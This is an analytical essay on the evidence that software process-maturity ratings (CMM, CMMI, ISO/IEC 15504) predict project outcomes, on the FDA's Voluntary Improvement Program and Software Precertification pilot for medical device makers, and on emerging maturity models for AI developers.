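The study's choice of data also limits what a buyer can learn from it. It included only projects that the appraisers had examined, and excluded every appraisal that the government had carried out to choose a contractor. This made sense for a study of process improvement, but a buyer relies on a rating when money depends on it, and usually for a project that nobody has appraised. The cost and schedule reports also came from the 12 months around each appraisal, so some of the performance that the rating was supposed to predict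 had happened before the appraisal.

### Which practices go with which results

A maturity level combines many process areas, so comparing levels with results cannot show which areas matter. In *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measure of Software Requirements Analysis Process Capability*, El Emam and Birk (1999) studied a single process, requirements analysis, which means working out what the software has to do. They used trials of ISO/IEC 15504, an international standard for process assessment that grades each process separately. Assessors graded requirements analysis on 56 projects in 29 organisational units around the world. The sponsor of each assessment, or a senior colleague, then rated the project from poor to excellent on six aspects of performance.

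In units with more than 50 IT staff, better requirements analysis was associated with higher productivity, with a correlation of about 0.6. El Emam and Birk suggest that clear requirements reduce rework later. Of the other five measures, only morale had a correlation above 0.3, the smallest they thought worth considering, and it was not statistically significant. In smaller units, they found no relationship between requirements analysis and any of the six measures.

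Oddly, projects with better requirements analysis got slightly worse marks for satisfying their requirements, in both large and small units. The correlations were below 0.3 in magnitude and could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that good requirements analysis helped with the outcome it should most obviously improve.

Their companion study, *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability* (El Emam and Birk, 1999), covered three more processes from the same trials: design, coding, and integration and testing. It compared ratings of each process with six measures of performance, giving 18 possible relationships for each size of unit. In large units, seven of the 18 passed the study's tests. Five of these involved design, where higher ratings went with better performance on every measure except productivity. Coding ratings were related only to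 keeping within budget, and integration and testing ratings only to productivity. In small units, only the relationship between design ratings and meeting schedules passed.

Different people usually assessed the processes and scored the projects, which is an improvement on surveys where one person provides both ratings. But a sponsor who has paid for an assessment has some reason to think well of projects that did well in it. It is also unclear whether organisation size is what matters. El Emam and Goldenson list several other studies in which size made no difference, and one in which standard processes were associated with success only in smaller organisations.

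El Emam and Birk also show mathematically why a combined score can mislead. Suppose one adds up a firm's scores on k processes. If each process has an average correlation a with performance, and the processes have an average correlation b with one another, the total has a correlation with performance of

r = a × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × b).

With five processes, an average correlation of a = 0.39 and b = 0.3, the formula gives about 0.6, which would be a strong result. But the same average could arise if one process had a correlation of 0.95 and the other four only 0.25 each. This need not matter to a buyer, because the total still identifies good suppliers, but a firm that spends money on all five processes may waste most of it.

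The formula also shows why adding up ratings of several processes usually predicts better than using the rating of just one, which would give a correlation of only 0.39 here. A maturity level benefits less from this because it is not a sum, and one failed area can keep a firm at Level 1.

### Projects at Level 5

Agrawal and Chari studied only projects at Level 5, the top of the scale. They collected data on 37 projects from four organisations, chosen for convenience from the 141 then at that level. They tested which factors affected effort, development time and the number of defects customers found in the first three months. Earlier researchers had blamed complexity, tight deadlines, weak staff and changing requirements, among other things. In these projects, only the size of the software made a significant difference. Agrawal and Chari concluded that very mature processes protect a project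 from the other factors.

Maturity may have weakened the effects of the other factors, which would be a valuable benefit. But with so many factors and only 37 projects, a real effect can easily fail to reach significance. The projects were also rather alike, since 34 of them were business applications. With no projects from lower levels to compare, we can't tell whether the other factors would have been just as hard to detect at Level 2.

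Their formulas forecast effort and development time to within about 12% on average, or about five weeks on a ten-month project. Defects were much harder to predict, even at firms with the highest rating. The average error was about 49%, so if customers found 20 defects in a product, the forecast would typically be off by about ten.

### Why rated firms may do better anyway

Most of these studies compare firms or projects that earned a high rating with others that did not. Firms decide whether to seek a rating, and the ones that do may already be better, which can skew the comparison.

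Suppose that 50 of 100 firms have excellent engineers and finish 80% of their projects on time, that the other 50 finish 40%, and that the practices in the model make no difference. The excellent firms have more time and money for appraisals, so 70% of them get a rating, compared with 30% of the ordinary firms. The 50 rated firms, 35 excellent and 15 ordinary, finish 68% of their projects on time, while the 50 unrated firms finish 52%. A researcher comparing the two groups might conclude that the practices work.

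A buyer in this example could still use the rating, because rated firms do perform better on average. Suppose the government then offers a valuable privilege to every rated firm, and 70% of the ordinary firms get a rating too. The rated and unrated groups are now each half excellent firms and half ordinary ones, so both finish 60% of their projects on time. The rating no longer predicts anything, even though every rated firm earned it honestly. Anyone who plans to reward a rating therefore needs to know whether the practices cause good results, not just whether the two have been correlated in the past.

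Few researchers have tried to separate the effects of the practices from those of the people using them. El Emam and Goldenson mention two studies that did. Clark found that projects following more of the CMM's practices took less effort, after adjusting for project size and staff experience. Krishnan and Kellner found that such projects delivered software with fewer defects, after adjusting for software size and staff ability, though according to Agrawal and Chari this result was significant only at the 10% level. A third study, by McGarry and colleagues, looked at 15 projects in one organisation. All its results were in the expected direction, but none was strong.

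Unfavourable studies may also be missing. El Emam and Birk warn that journals prefer significant results, and that people with a large stake in process assessment may withhold reports that show no benefit. Some gaps in the data, however, make ratings look less predictive than they are. Firms at low levels rarely keep records of defects or effort, so they drop out of studies that need such records. The remaining firms are more alike, which weakens any correlation between ratings and results. It is hard to say which bias is larger, but the bias towards favourable results is easier to see in the SEI's collections.

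### The case for the ratings

El Emam and Goldenson knew about nearly all these problems and still reached a favourable view. Goldenson worked at the SEI and helped write two of its studies, so he was not neutral, but the review is careful. It excludes studies with questionable data or methods and lists what nobody had yet shown.

They argue that by 1999 critics could no longer complain of a lack of evidence. Process assessment had a rich body of research compared with other popular ideas in software engineering, such as object-oriented techniques. Studies using questionnaires, appraisals or project records tended to find that higher capability goes with better performance. Each method has its own weaknesses, so their agreement adds some weight to the finding. This seems a fair summary of the evidence. It would be surprising if planning, code reviews and version control made no difference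 at all.

Herbsleb argues that a manager has to place good bets and can't always wait for conclusive results. That reasoning suits a firm trying out peer reviews, which it can drop if they don't help, but an outsider who relies on a rating gets no feedback on it until something goes wrong.

They listed many gaps in the evidence. No study had shown that better processes cause better results, and none that they knew of had tested whether results become less variable as maturity rises, one of the three benefits that Paulk and colleagues had predicted. Two studies suggested that the gains shrink at higher levels of capability. This might only be because defects cannot fall below zero, but if the pattern is real, a buyer will learn less from the difference between Levels 4 and 5 than from the difference between Levels 1 and 2.

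El Emam and Goldenson also discuss an earlier theory of stages. In 1973 Richard Nolan used the budgets of three firms to propose that companies pass through four stages in managing their computing. Textbooks presented the theory as well established, but researchers who tested it could not confirm most of its predictions. The CMM has done better than that, but Nolan's theory shows that a plausible set of levels can become widely accepted without much evidence.

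Researchers have tested most later maturity models far less than the CMM. *A measurement framework to assess software maturity models* (Alshareef, 2025) cites a review by dos Santos-Neto and Costa of 409 articles on maturity models published between 1973 and 2017. Only 12 of them, or 3%, dealt with validating a model. Alshareef exempts CMMI and ISO/IEC 15504 from this criticism because firms have used them so widely. Wide use is weak evidence that a model works, since many firms adopted the CMM because their customers insisted on it. A better reason for the exemption is that researchers have at least compared ratings under both models with results. That evidence doesn't apply to a new maturity model in another field just because the new model also has five levels.

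### From an average to a single firm

Even if better firms are much more likely to earn a rating, a buyer or regulator still has to decide about one particular firm. Suppose that 70 out of 100 firms are good and 30 are poor, and that good firms earn the rating 60% of the time and poor firms 30% of the time.

| | Rated | Not rated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good firms | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Poor firms | 9 | 21 | 30 |
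| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |
| Share that are poor | 18% | 43% | 30% |

The rating is clearly informative, since an unrated firm is more than twice as likely to be poor as a rated one. But about 18% of the rated firms in the table are still poor, and the unrated firms include more good ones (28) than poor ones (21). The correlation between being good and being rated is about 0.28, close to the 0.3 that El Emam and Birk took as their minimum. A correlation worth publishing can therefore leave a lot of doubt about any one firm.

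How much to doubt the rating depends on how many firms do poor work and how often those firms get the rating. Nobody has measured either number well. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption | Share of rated firms that are poor |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 18% |
| Only 10% of all firms are poor | 5% |
| Half of all firms are poor | 33% |
| Poor firms earn the rating 10% of the time | 7% |
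| Poor firms earn the rating 45% of the time | 24% |

How people use a rating matters as much as how accurate it is. Suppose an inspector has time to visit 49 firms and always recognises a poor one. If she picks them at random, she can expect to find about 15 of the 30 poor firms. If she visits the 49 unrated firms instead, she finds 21. But if firms know that a rating means no visit, the nine poor firms that are rated can avoid inspection for as long as they keep their rating. She could prevent this by visiting mostly unrated firms and a few rated ones.

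The Air Force projects show the same overlap in real data. The typical Level 3 project came much closer to its cost target than the typical Level 2 project. But the two worst Level 3 projects missed their targets by just over 20%, further than four of the 11 projects at Level 2 and one of the three at Level 1.

### What the studies can tell us about safety

These studies measured costs, delays, productivity, satisfaction and defects, but not harm to people. A firm can do well on the first four and still sell dangerous software. Defect counts are a better guide to safety, but an imperfect one. For example, according to El Emam and Birk, the study of 30 products at one IT firm counted defects found during system and acceptance testing. A low count may mean that the product had few defects, or that the testers missed them.

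The later study of severe defects comes closest to evidence about safety. It suggests that better processes remove more than trivial mistakes. But Harter and colleagues defined severity by the damage a defect did to the operation of an inventory system, where a bad failure loses data or stops work. They also estimated how likely a detected defect was to be severe, so the result does not cover undetected defects.

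Improvement programmes do not always have this effect. Harter and colleagues cite Hewlett-Packard, which set out to cut both its defect density and its serious defects tenfold. After nine years, its defect density had fallen to a sixth of its original level, but critical and serious defects had fallen only to two-fifths of theirs. If both figures refer to the same amount of code, the share of defects that were critical or serious more than doubled. The software had clearly improved, but anyone who judged its safety by the total number of defects would have overestimated the progress.

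Harter and colleagues found that process improvement helps less when requirements are ambiguous or incomplete. They also cite earlier research in which the most severe defects generally came from mistakes in the requirements. If these findings hold for safety-critical products, process maturity will offer the least protection when nobody has worked out exactly what a safe product should do.

Serious accidents are also too rare for studies of this size. Suppose 1% of products from less mature firms cause a serious accident and high maturity cuts this to 0.5%. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 4,700 products from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a benefit this large. The studies here covered a few dozen products or projects at most. Recalls are probably easier to count than accidents, so recall data from appraised makers of medical devices would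 be a more practical test.

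## Regulatory relief for appraised medical device makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds the recall records that such a test would need. It has also tried twice to lighten regulation for firms that undergo an appraisal, and these attempts are the closest tests so far of regulatory relief for process maturity. In the Voluntary Improvement Program, outside appraisers use a version of CMMI to examine sites that make medical devices. The FDA then inspects those sites less often and aims to handle some of their paperwork faster. In the Software Precertification pilot, from 2017 to 2022, the agency explored whether it could appraise a software developer and then give its products a lighter review, or in some cases no review.

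US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Before a company can sell a Class III device, such as a pacemaker, the FDA usually has to approve it based on evidence that the specific device is safe and effective. The agency also inspects factories, and the maker of an approved device has to notify it of certain changes to the manufacturing process. The Voluntary Improvement Program eases these checks on manufacturing. The precertification pilot was more ambitious because it aimed to ease the review of the product itself.

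### Why the FDA changed CMMI

The FDA launched its Case for Quality initiative in 2011 because it thought device makers focused on complying with regulations at the expense of quality. It later worked with the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a public-private partnership. In 2015 MDIC and the consultancy Deloitte compared several maturity models and chose CMMI. According to the CMMI Institute's *Case for Quality Voluntary Manufacturing and Product Quality Pilot Program Results*, people with bad experiences of CMMI immediately warned the FDA about it, and the agency asked the Defense Department and several companies what had gone wrong.

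Their answers were consistent. When a firm needed a certain level to get a benefit, the level became another compliance requirement, and the firm adopted practices it could not keep up. When managers imposed the model as a checklist, the resulting behaviour did not reflect how people worked. Rigorous appraisals for a rating also led firms to spend their time producing documents for the appraisers.

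The FDA designed its pilot, which began in January 2018, to avoid these problems. Sites did not have to reach any maturity level to stay in the pilot or receive relief. Appraisers spent most of their time with the people who did the work. The FDA also withheld the appraisal questions so that sites could not prepare for them. At first, sites still prepared as if for an inspection, and appraisers needed about a day to win their trust. The CMMI Institute then paired newcomers with firms that had already been through an appraisal. This presumably calmed people, but it must also have weakened the secrecy, since the mentors could tell newcomers what to expect.

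### Entry and the yearly appraisal

*CDRH's Case for Quality and CMMI* (Lear and Kaplan, 2022) reports that the pilot became a permanent programme in 2021. The FDA's guidance on its own role in the programme is *Fostering Medical Device Improvement* (2023). Each site joins separately, and the company pays for the appraisal. A site can join only if FDA inspectors found either nothing that called for action or only problems that the site could correct voluntarily. A site with serious unresolved violations cannot join, but ISACA, which runs the appraisals, says the site can become eligible once the FDA has verified its corrections in a follow-up inspection.

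The first appraisal covers 11 practice areas, chosen for the pilot when CMMI's development model had 25. They include planning, estimating, configuration management, quality assurance and governance, which concerns how senior managers support the work. Risk management was among the areas left out. The CMMI Institute gives three reasons: sites had already satisfied the FDA's rules on risk, the FDA had examined their risk assessments when it reviewed their products, and another practice area covered how those assessments shaped the instructions for making the device. These reasons are sensible, but the omission leaves much of the most safety-critical work to ordinary regulation.

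An appraisal in the pilot was meant to take no more than five working days. The lead appraiser needed experience of at least 30 earlier appraisals. The team could include a trained employee of the site, but that employee could not answer questions or guide colleagues. A site repeats the appraisal every year and meets its lead appraiser every quarter. From the second year, it can swap some practice areas for others. Pilot sites often replaced areas in which they had done well with ones they wanted to improve. This helps find new weaknesses but makes a site's scores hard to compare from year to year.

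Device makers must have a system for correcting defects and preventing them from recurring. The pilot's appraisals suggested that companies ran these systems more to demonstrate compliance than to solve problems. Every site had passed the FDA's checks before joining, so the agency's inspections had apparently missed this. This is some evidence that appraisers who talk to staff can learn how a firm works in practice.

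### What the FDA sees and what it relaxes

The FDA receives a summary score for each practice area at each site, but not the detailed findings or the site's improvement plan. The site gets no rating or certificate, and appraisers do not look for violations. As in Humphrey's first assessments at IBM, staff have more reason to be frank if their problems are not disclosed outside the site. But the agency then knows less about the sites to which it gives relief.

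Sites also report performance measures every quarter. The pilot began with a standard form for reporting counts of open and closed risks and issues, but participants found it confusing. The FDA then let them send whatever measures they already used, and at first they sent figures on compliance because they assumed the agency wanted those. Sites now choose their own measures in areas such as safety and reliability. These can show whether a site is improving by its own standards, but the FDA cannot easily use them to compare sites.

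The relief comes in several forms.

| Check | Usual arrangement | For a site in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Routine surveillance inspection | On a schedule based on risk | None for the first two years |
| Notice of a change in manufacturing | Review within 30 days | Shorter notice, with a goal of 10 days |
| Moving production to another site | Review within 180 days | Shorter submission, with a goal of 25 days if the new site is also in the programme |
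| Manufacturing part of a new application | Full submission | Shorter submission |
| Inspection because of a suspected problem | At any time | At any time |

The two review goals apply only as the FDA's resources permit. The shorter submissions are available for devices that need premarket approval and for a smaller group of devices for rare conditions. A site that makes only lower-risk devices therefore gains little beyond fewer inspections.

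An appraisal replaces general information about the site's methods, so a shorter notice leaves out details such as how the site approves changes, how it will monitor the new process and why its sampling plan is statistically sound. The site must still describe the change and summarise the tests that show the device remains safe and effective. Sara Royce, who leads a team of FDA reviewers, explained in a webinar that reviewers ask for more when those summaries lack detail. Changes to the device's software or design follow a different procedure.

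The shorter notice also omits the summary of how a site vetted a new supplier, even though the pilot excluded supplier management from the appraisal. That part of the relief must have another basis, presumably the site's inspection record.

In the pilot, sites could also skip routine inspections as soon as they signed a contract for an appraisal, and the first appraisal came 116 days after enrolment on average. A site with poor scores got the same relief as one with excellent scores. So the programme really tests what happens when a regulator rewards sites with clean records for agreeing to an appraisal and coaching, not whether mature sites deserve lighter regulation. The scores may still have some influence, because FDA officials say they consider them when deciding whether a site needs an inspection.

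### The fast lane fills up

The pilot started well. *CDRH's Case for Quality Pilot Gains Momentum* (Mulero, 2018) reported that the FDA had reviewed 35 submissions in five days or less, averaging 2.8 days, and had finished one within 13 hours. It had also waived 40 routine inspections and four preapproval inspections.

By October 2024 about 120 sites had enrolled. According to the FDA's webinar transcript *The Voluntary Improvement Program* (2024), submissions from the programme had grown from less than 1% of all 30-day notices to about 38%. The average review time had also grown, and reviewers were missing their goal more often than the agency wanted. The goals were already less demanding than in the pilot, when the FDA aimed to review a manufacturing change in five working days and a site change in ten.

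Erin Keith, the FDA adviser who presented these figures, attributed some of the delay to the firms. Some notices described changes too vaguely, promised future tests instead of reporting results, or concerned changes too complex for a summary. *Stakeholders seek tweaks to FDA’s voluntary improvement program guidance* (Craven, 2022) reports that the manufacturer W. L. Gore & Associates, commenting on a draft of the guidance, complained that the FDA's reviewers were also inconsistent. Gore said one reviewer had rejected the shorter form because the notice contained data on whether a material was safe for the body, while another had accepted it for a similar change.

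A fast lane is also bound to work less well as more sites use it. Suppose notices take 25 days on average, and reviewers then start handling those from appraised sites first, in 10 days. If the shorter form saves the reviewers no work, the overall average stays at 25 days, so everyone else waits longer.

| Share of notices in the fast lane | Average wait for the rest |
|---|---|
| 1% | 25.2 days |
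| 10% | 26.7 days |
| 25% | 30 days |
| 38% | 34.2 days |

At 1% the other firms would hardly notice, but at 38% their average wait would exceed the FDA's 30-day limit for reviewing a notice, and reviewers would have to slow down the fast lane. The real figures are better to the extent that shorter notices save work, which FDA reviewers said they could. But the early participants benefited partly from being at the front of the queue, and a regulator can't put every firm there.

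### Do appraised sites have fewer recalls?

In 2024, the FDA reported that recalls appeared to be falling faster at sites in the programme than at other sites. The pattern also appeared in Class I recalls, the most serious kind, and across several types of device. Keith called the assessment preliminary but described the trend as a sign that the programme was improving patient safety.

This result bears on safety more directly than the SEI's figures on cost and productivity. But the sites differ from the rest of the industry in ways that could produce the same trend even if the appraisals had no effect. They joined with clean inspection records, and their executives, who had agreed to pay for an appraisal that no law requires, may already have been spending more on quality.

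The sites may also have had more recalls to begin with. In June 2019, 40 of the 46 active sites belonged to large or medium-sized manufacturers, and 31 of them made Class III devices. Suppose sites in the programme averaged 2 recalls a year and other sites 0.4, and both figures then fell by a quarter. Recalls would fall by 0.5 per site in the programme and by 0.1 elsewhere. On a chart of recall numbers, the programme sites would seem to improve five times as fast, although both groups improved by the same proportion.

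Some sites may have joined after an unusually bad year, in which case their recalls would probably have fallen anyway. Withdrawals can also distort the comparison, because the remaining sites look better if analysts stop counting those that left to deal with more urgent problems.

The relief itself could also lower the number of recalls. FDA inspectors sometimes find problems that lead to recalls, and new participants have two years without routine inspections, so some defects may go unnoticed for longer. But participants promise to tell the FDA about safety problems early, which should produce more recalls, at least at first.

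Chance could also explain a fall in Class I recalls, the most serious kind. If the 120 sites had six one year and three the next, the number would have halved. But if nine recalls occurred at random over the two years, the second year would have three or fewer about one time in four.

Even so, the programme could well reduce recalls by coaching factories to find the causes of their defects. The FDA could test this much better by matching each site with a similar one outside the programme, comparing their recalls before and after the first one joined, and continuing to count sites that leave. A lottery during the pilot would have been better still. The agency lacked the staff to take many more sites, so it could have drawn lots among suitable applicants and compared the winners with those still waiting. It no longer limits enrolment, but it could still give applicants random starting dates.

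The FDA also reported that in eight years no appraisal had raised a problem that jeopardized a site's participation. The entry requirements may keep bad sites out. But appraisers are not well placed to catch a dangerous site, because they do not check whether sites obey the law and they want staff to speak freely. With no failures on record, nobody can tell whether the appraisal would detect a site that should fail.

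The evidence for other reported benefits is weaker. In a 2024 survey with 362 respondents, 95% said that the appraisal had identified ways to improve product quality, but this measures satisfaction more than safety. MDIC's *Continuously Enhancing Patient Safety is Everyone's Responsibility* says that participants "experience" benefits including a 95% fall in complaints per million, a 90% cut in the time needed to find the cause of a problem, a 70% fall in staff turnover and a 62% rise in daily production. All four figures match a single case study that Lear and Kaplan presented in 2022. That site is not typical of the programme, just as the SEI's hand-picked early adopters were not typical of organisations using the CMM.

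### The same appraiser for six years

By 2025, Fisher & Paykel Healthcare had been in the programme for six years with the same lead appraiser. Roseanne Leaupepe, who manages its quality systems, said this had "made a huge difference" (Craven, 2025, *MedCon*). The appraiser understood the business well enough to help staff find the causes of problems instead of treating symptoms.

This is an advantage, because a newcomer with a week on site has to spend much of it learning how the factory works, and may accept an explanation that someone who has heard it three years running would question. But the lead appraiser also helps the site plan its improvements, coaches it every quarter and then judges the results, so after a few years the appraiser is partly assessing their own advice. They may also become friends with the staff, or stop noticing weaknesses that have always been there.

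The appraiser has a financial interest as well. ISACA tells potential recruits that the work offers "recurring income opportunities". The FDA's programme has the same person coach and appraise a firm by design, whereas the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme separates preparing a firm from certifying it. ISACA has procedures to prevent conflicts of interest and checks the quality of the reports, but these might not reveal that an appraiser had grown too comfortable with a site.

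An appraiser's familiarity with a site does little harm while no regulatory relief depends on the scores, because the appraiser has no reason to inflate them. If the FDA began using scores to decide which sites to inspect, that familiarity would become a serious weakness. The programme could keep most of the benefit by keeping the coach and sending an appraiser who doesn't know the site every two or three years.

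### Why the programme is voluntary

Keith argued that the programme works only because it is voluntary. If the FDA required it, she said, some firms would do the bare minimum, as they already do with the existing rules. Some defence contractors pursued the rating instead of the practices, which supports her argument.

Box-ticking can happen without a legal requirement, though. Software firms, for example, sought Level 5 to please customers. As relief becomes more valuable, device makers will have more reason to join for the relief alone. The draft guidance offered benefits to sites that showed "improvements in the appraisal results". Medtronic, a large manufacturer, warned that if the FDA looked for rising scores, sites might hide problems and avoid new areas where they would at first score badly. The final guidance refers instead to continued engagement and to "sustained or improved capabilities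 and performance". This wording is better, but sites could still read it as a request for good scores.

A voluntary programme also tends to attract the sites that need it least, and the FDA strengthens this tendency by excluding sites with serious violations. But that may suit the purpose of the relief, which frees inspectors to visit worse factories. Patients could benefit from those visits even if the appraisals achieved nothing, provided the FDA does send inspectors there.

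The programme is still running. Keith told a conference in April 2025 that the FDA was "very committed" to it, and that it was one of the few things agency staff were then discussing in public. *Smaller Companies Next Frontier for FDA's Voluntary Improvement Program* (Orr, 2025) reported that smaller manufacturers might be reluctant to join. Cost had driven some of them out of the pilot, although ISACA now charges them less. In 2026 the FDA still listed the programme on its *Voluntary Improvement Program* page, and ISACA was still inviting sites to apply. MDIC was advertising a "systemic downward recall trend" without repeating the FDA's caution that the assessment was preliminary.

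The inspections that participants avoid changed on 2 February 2026, when the FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), a manual for its staff, took effect and applied a new regulation on quality management. The FDA now schedules inspections of every device maker according to risk, so a site with a good record may face few routine inspections even outside the programme. If so, the two-year break is worth less to the sites that qualify for it.

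### Appraising software developers

Congress designed the FDA's rules for medical devices in 1976 with physical products in mind, but a software developer may update an app every few weeks. The FDA's precertification pilot covered software that is itself a medical device, such as an app that helps to diagnose a disease. The FDA planned to appraise the developer, decide whether a given product needed review before sale, carry out a shortened review if it did, and then monitor how the product performed in use (Lenz, 2022, *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*).

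*The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022) sets out the plan's three premises. The first is the familiar one that good development processes lead to safe and effective software. The second is that some of the information in each application describes the developer in general and would be the same for its other products. The third is that making sure a developer keeps to good processes can be more effective than reviewing the same information again for every device. The pilot was too small to test the first premise against harm to patients.

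FDA staff carried out the appraisals themselves. They met people from software engineering, security, clinical affairs, customer service and other departments, and examined 12 topics, including risk management, testing and supplier management. The first appraisals took three or four days on site. Staff later gathered much of the evidence remotely, partly because of COVID-19.

The staff learned more from data on whether processes worked than from reading the procedures. They noticed that developers differed in maturity. Some could show that they followed their documented processes. Others also tracked indicators of safety and effectiveness, and the most mature could give examples of improving a process or a device because of an indicator.

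The FDA collected 250 indicators and related measures from the appraisals, a public workshop, written comments and published research. It sorted the common ones into nine categories, such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawals of faulty updates). To turn these indicators into a standard, somebody still has to decide what counts as a good result. For example, frequent rollbacks might mean that a developer tests its updates poorly, or that it reacts quickly to small problems that others ignore.

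The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, because the FDA did not want to restrict their design too soon. Their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The FDA concluded that a regular programme would have to define in advance what appraisers would examine, so that developers could prepare and different appraisal teams would work consistently.

It had decided the opposite for factories, where it withheld the questions to stop sites from preparing. Secrecy is acceptable when the answers have no consequences for those being appraised. A developer that could lose a faster route to market would reasonably expect to know the criteria, but publishing them would also make it easier to stage good practices for the appraisers.

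### The mock packages

To find out whether an appraisal could replace part of a product review, the FDA put together "mock" packages. Each combined information from the developer's appraisal with selected parts of an ordinary application, leaving out some of the usual software documents. Staff reviewed the packages and compared the outcomes with those of ordinary reviews. They used applications that the FDA had already decided and new ones from volunteers. Every new product still went through ordinary review, so the experiment put no patients at risk.

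The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) gives interim results. The appraisals provided useful background, but reviewers still needed some of the missing documents to reach a comparable decision. Which ones they needed varied, but the documents connecting a product's intended use with its clinical evaluation and performance were essential. For monitoring after sale, developers had plenty of data on how people used their software and how well it ran, but the FDA found it harder to identify measures of whether it improved health.

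The FDA also tried summaries of different lengths. Reviewers could work with a short statement that a developer was precertified, if they weren't expected to check the basis for it, or with a detailed report to study alongside the device. Summaries in between raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. Lenz points out that a detailed report might be as much work for the developer as the documents it was supposed to replace. A short statement avoids that work, but only if reviewers are willing to trust the appraisal completely.

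One weakness of the comparison was that it treated the ordinary review as correct. Reviewers who are used to certain documents may ask for them out of habit, and the FDA admitted that its staff varied in how they used the information in applications. A better test would have followed the products for several years to see which method missed more faults, but it would have needed far more products than the pilot had.

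### Nine participants and an old law

The pilot had only nine participants, largely because of the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or organisations. The FDA also limited formal trials to the "De Novo" route, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market, and few suitable products came forward.

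The De Novo route caused another difficulty because when the FDA authorises a new kind of device this way, it sets conditions that also apply to later devices of the same kind. If it had written precertification into those conditions, they would have bound companies that had never joined the pilot. The agency also could not require participants to provide more information than was already legally required. Participants volunteered a good deal, but in different forms that were hard to compare. In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot and said the plan was not practical unless Congress changed the law.

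Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who represents device companies, had warned the FDA about these legal limits for years. He told Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, that the agency had wasted time and resources on a scheme it should have known it could not carry out. He also feared it would now ask Congress for too much discretion. Thompson preferred an approach from a 2019 FDA paper on machine-learning products. A company describes in advance how a product may change and how it will test each change, and the FDA reviews this plan for that product. The company can then update the product faster, and the FDA does not have to judge the company's culture.

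### What an appraisal could not replace

In addition to the legal obstacles, the FDA found that appraising an organisation could not replace product-specific review of clinical performance and cybersecurity "for all moderate-risk devices". It considered these reviews particularly valuable for higher-risk and novel products.

The wording leaves open whether an appraisal might be enough for some moderate-risk (Class II) devices. But the FDA added that it would need to do more work before it could identify even low-risk devices that could be sold based on an appraisal alone. Lenz took the finding to mean that Class II devices still need review before sale.

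The FDA's explanation is that devices differ too much in their uses and technology. Suppose a developer with an excellent app for detecting irregular heartbeats uses the same careful methods to make one that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Whether the new app misses cancers on dark skin depends on which photographs the developer used to build and test it, and whether an attacker can alter its results depends on how it stores and sends data. An appraisal can show only that the developer has a procedure for checking such things, so someone still has to examine the app itself.

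This finding is the judgement of FDA staff, based on few products and a handful of firms, and they did not measure an error rate. It still deserves a lot of weight, because the FDA had a strong incentive to report that appraisals could do more. The agency had proposed precertification, promoted it for five years and still wanted Congress to make something like it possible. The firms had also volunteered for a pilot aimed at developers with a strong culture of quality. If an appraisal could not replace product review at these firms, it is unlikely to do so across a whole industry.

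The FDA still saw some value in appraisals, because it thought reviewers could consider information about a developer's methods once and apply it to several products. A thorough appraisal might reduce the number of products that need individual review, and the remaining reviews could concentrate on clinical performance, cybersecurity and other things an appraisal cannot reveal. Factories in the Voluntary Improvement Program already get roughly this kind of relief, since they can leave general methods out of a notice but still include the test results.

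The work this would save depends on how many products a developer submits. Suppose an ordinary review takes 100 hours, 40 of them on the developer's general methods, and a yearly appraisal takes 150 hours.

| Products submitted in a year | Ordinary reviews | Appraisal plus shorter reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 210 hours |
| 4 | 400 hours | 390 hours |
| 10 | 1,000 hours | 750 hours |

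With these figures, the FDA would save time only on developers that submit at least four products a year. A start-up with a single app would take the FDA more than twice as much work as before. The start-up would also have less of a record to show the appraisers, and Al-Faruque notes that precertification would probably have favoured established companies for this reason. A regulator could avoid both problems by leaving small developers on the ordinary route, but their larger competitors would then reach the market faster, even if their products were no safer.

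## What a maturity rating could and could not show about an AI developer

The FDA piloted its appraisals with firms that make medical apps. No regulator appears to have run a similar pilot with frontier AI developers, but consultants already sell maturity appraisals for AI. The SEI and the consultancy Accenture reviewed more than 100 earlier efforts when they wrote a maturity model for AI in 2026. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations*, those efforts lacked measurable criteria, defined practices inconsistently and adapted poorly to rapid advances in AI.

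The new model grades companies on how well they adopt AI, from "exploratory" to "future-ready". MITRE's competing model also measures adoption, along 20 dimensions. Neither grade is meant to show an outsider whether an AI system is dangerous.

The earlier paper *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) came closer to that question. It bases a maturity model on NIST's voluntary guidance for managing AI risks. An evaluator scores up to 60 statements about a company's practices from 1 to 5, such as that it regularly documents security problems in its AI systems. Each score depends on how much of the guidance the company's work covers, how systematic the work is, and how many kinds of people contribute to it.

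The evaluator can then average the scores, which is much more lenient than CMMI, where one failed area can keep a firm at Level 1. A company with nine scores of 5 and one of 1 averages 4.6, even if the 1 is for the most important practice.

Dotan and colleagues did not score results such as how fair a system is, partly so that companies could interpret fairness in their own context. They acknowledged that a company could therefore score well and still do harm. They also expected scores to vary widely between evaluators.

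### CMMI AI Maturity

CMMI AI Maturity (CMMI AIM), launched in mid-2026, is the newest descendant of the CMM. It adds guidance on AI to all 31 of CMMI's practice areas and to nearly half of individual practices. According to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026), it applies to organisations that build, buy or use AI, whether the AI advises people, acts under their oversight or acts alone. A firm's AIM rating is separate from its ordinary CMMI rating.

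The scheme has eight domains, but an appraisal does not have to cover them all.

| Domain | Main concern | In an AIM appraisal |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data quality and where data comes from | Required |
| Security | Secure use of AI platforms and tools | Required |
| Development | Building AI systems, or building with AI | At least one of Development and Services |
| Services | Delivering services that use AI | At least one of Development and Services |
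| Safety | Harm to users and society | Optional |
| People | Preparing staff to work with AI | Optional |
| Suppliers | Partners that provide AI | Optional |
| Virtual | Remote collaboration | Optional |

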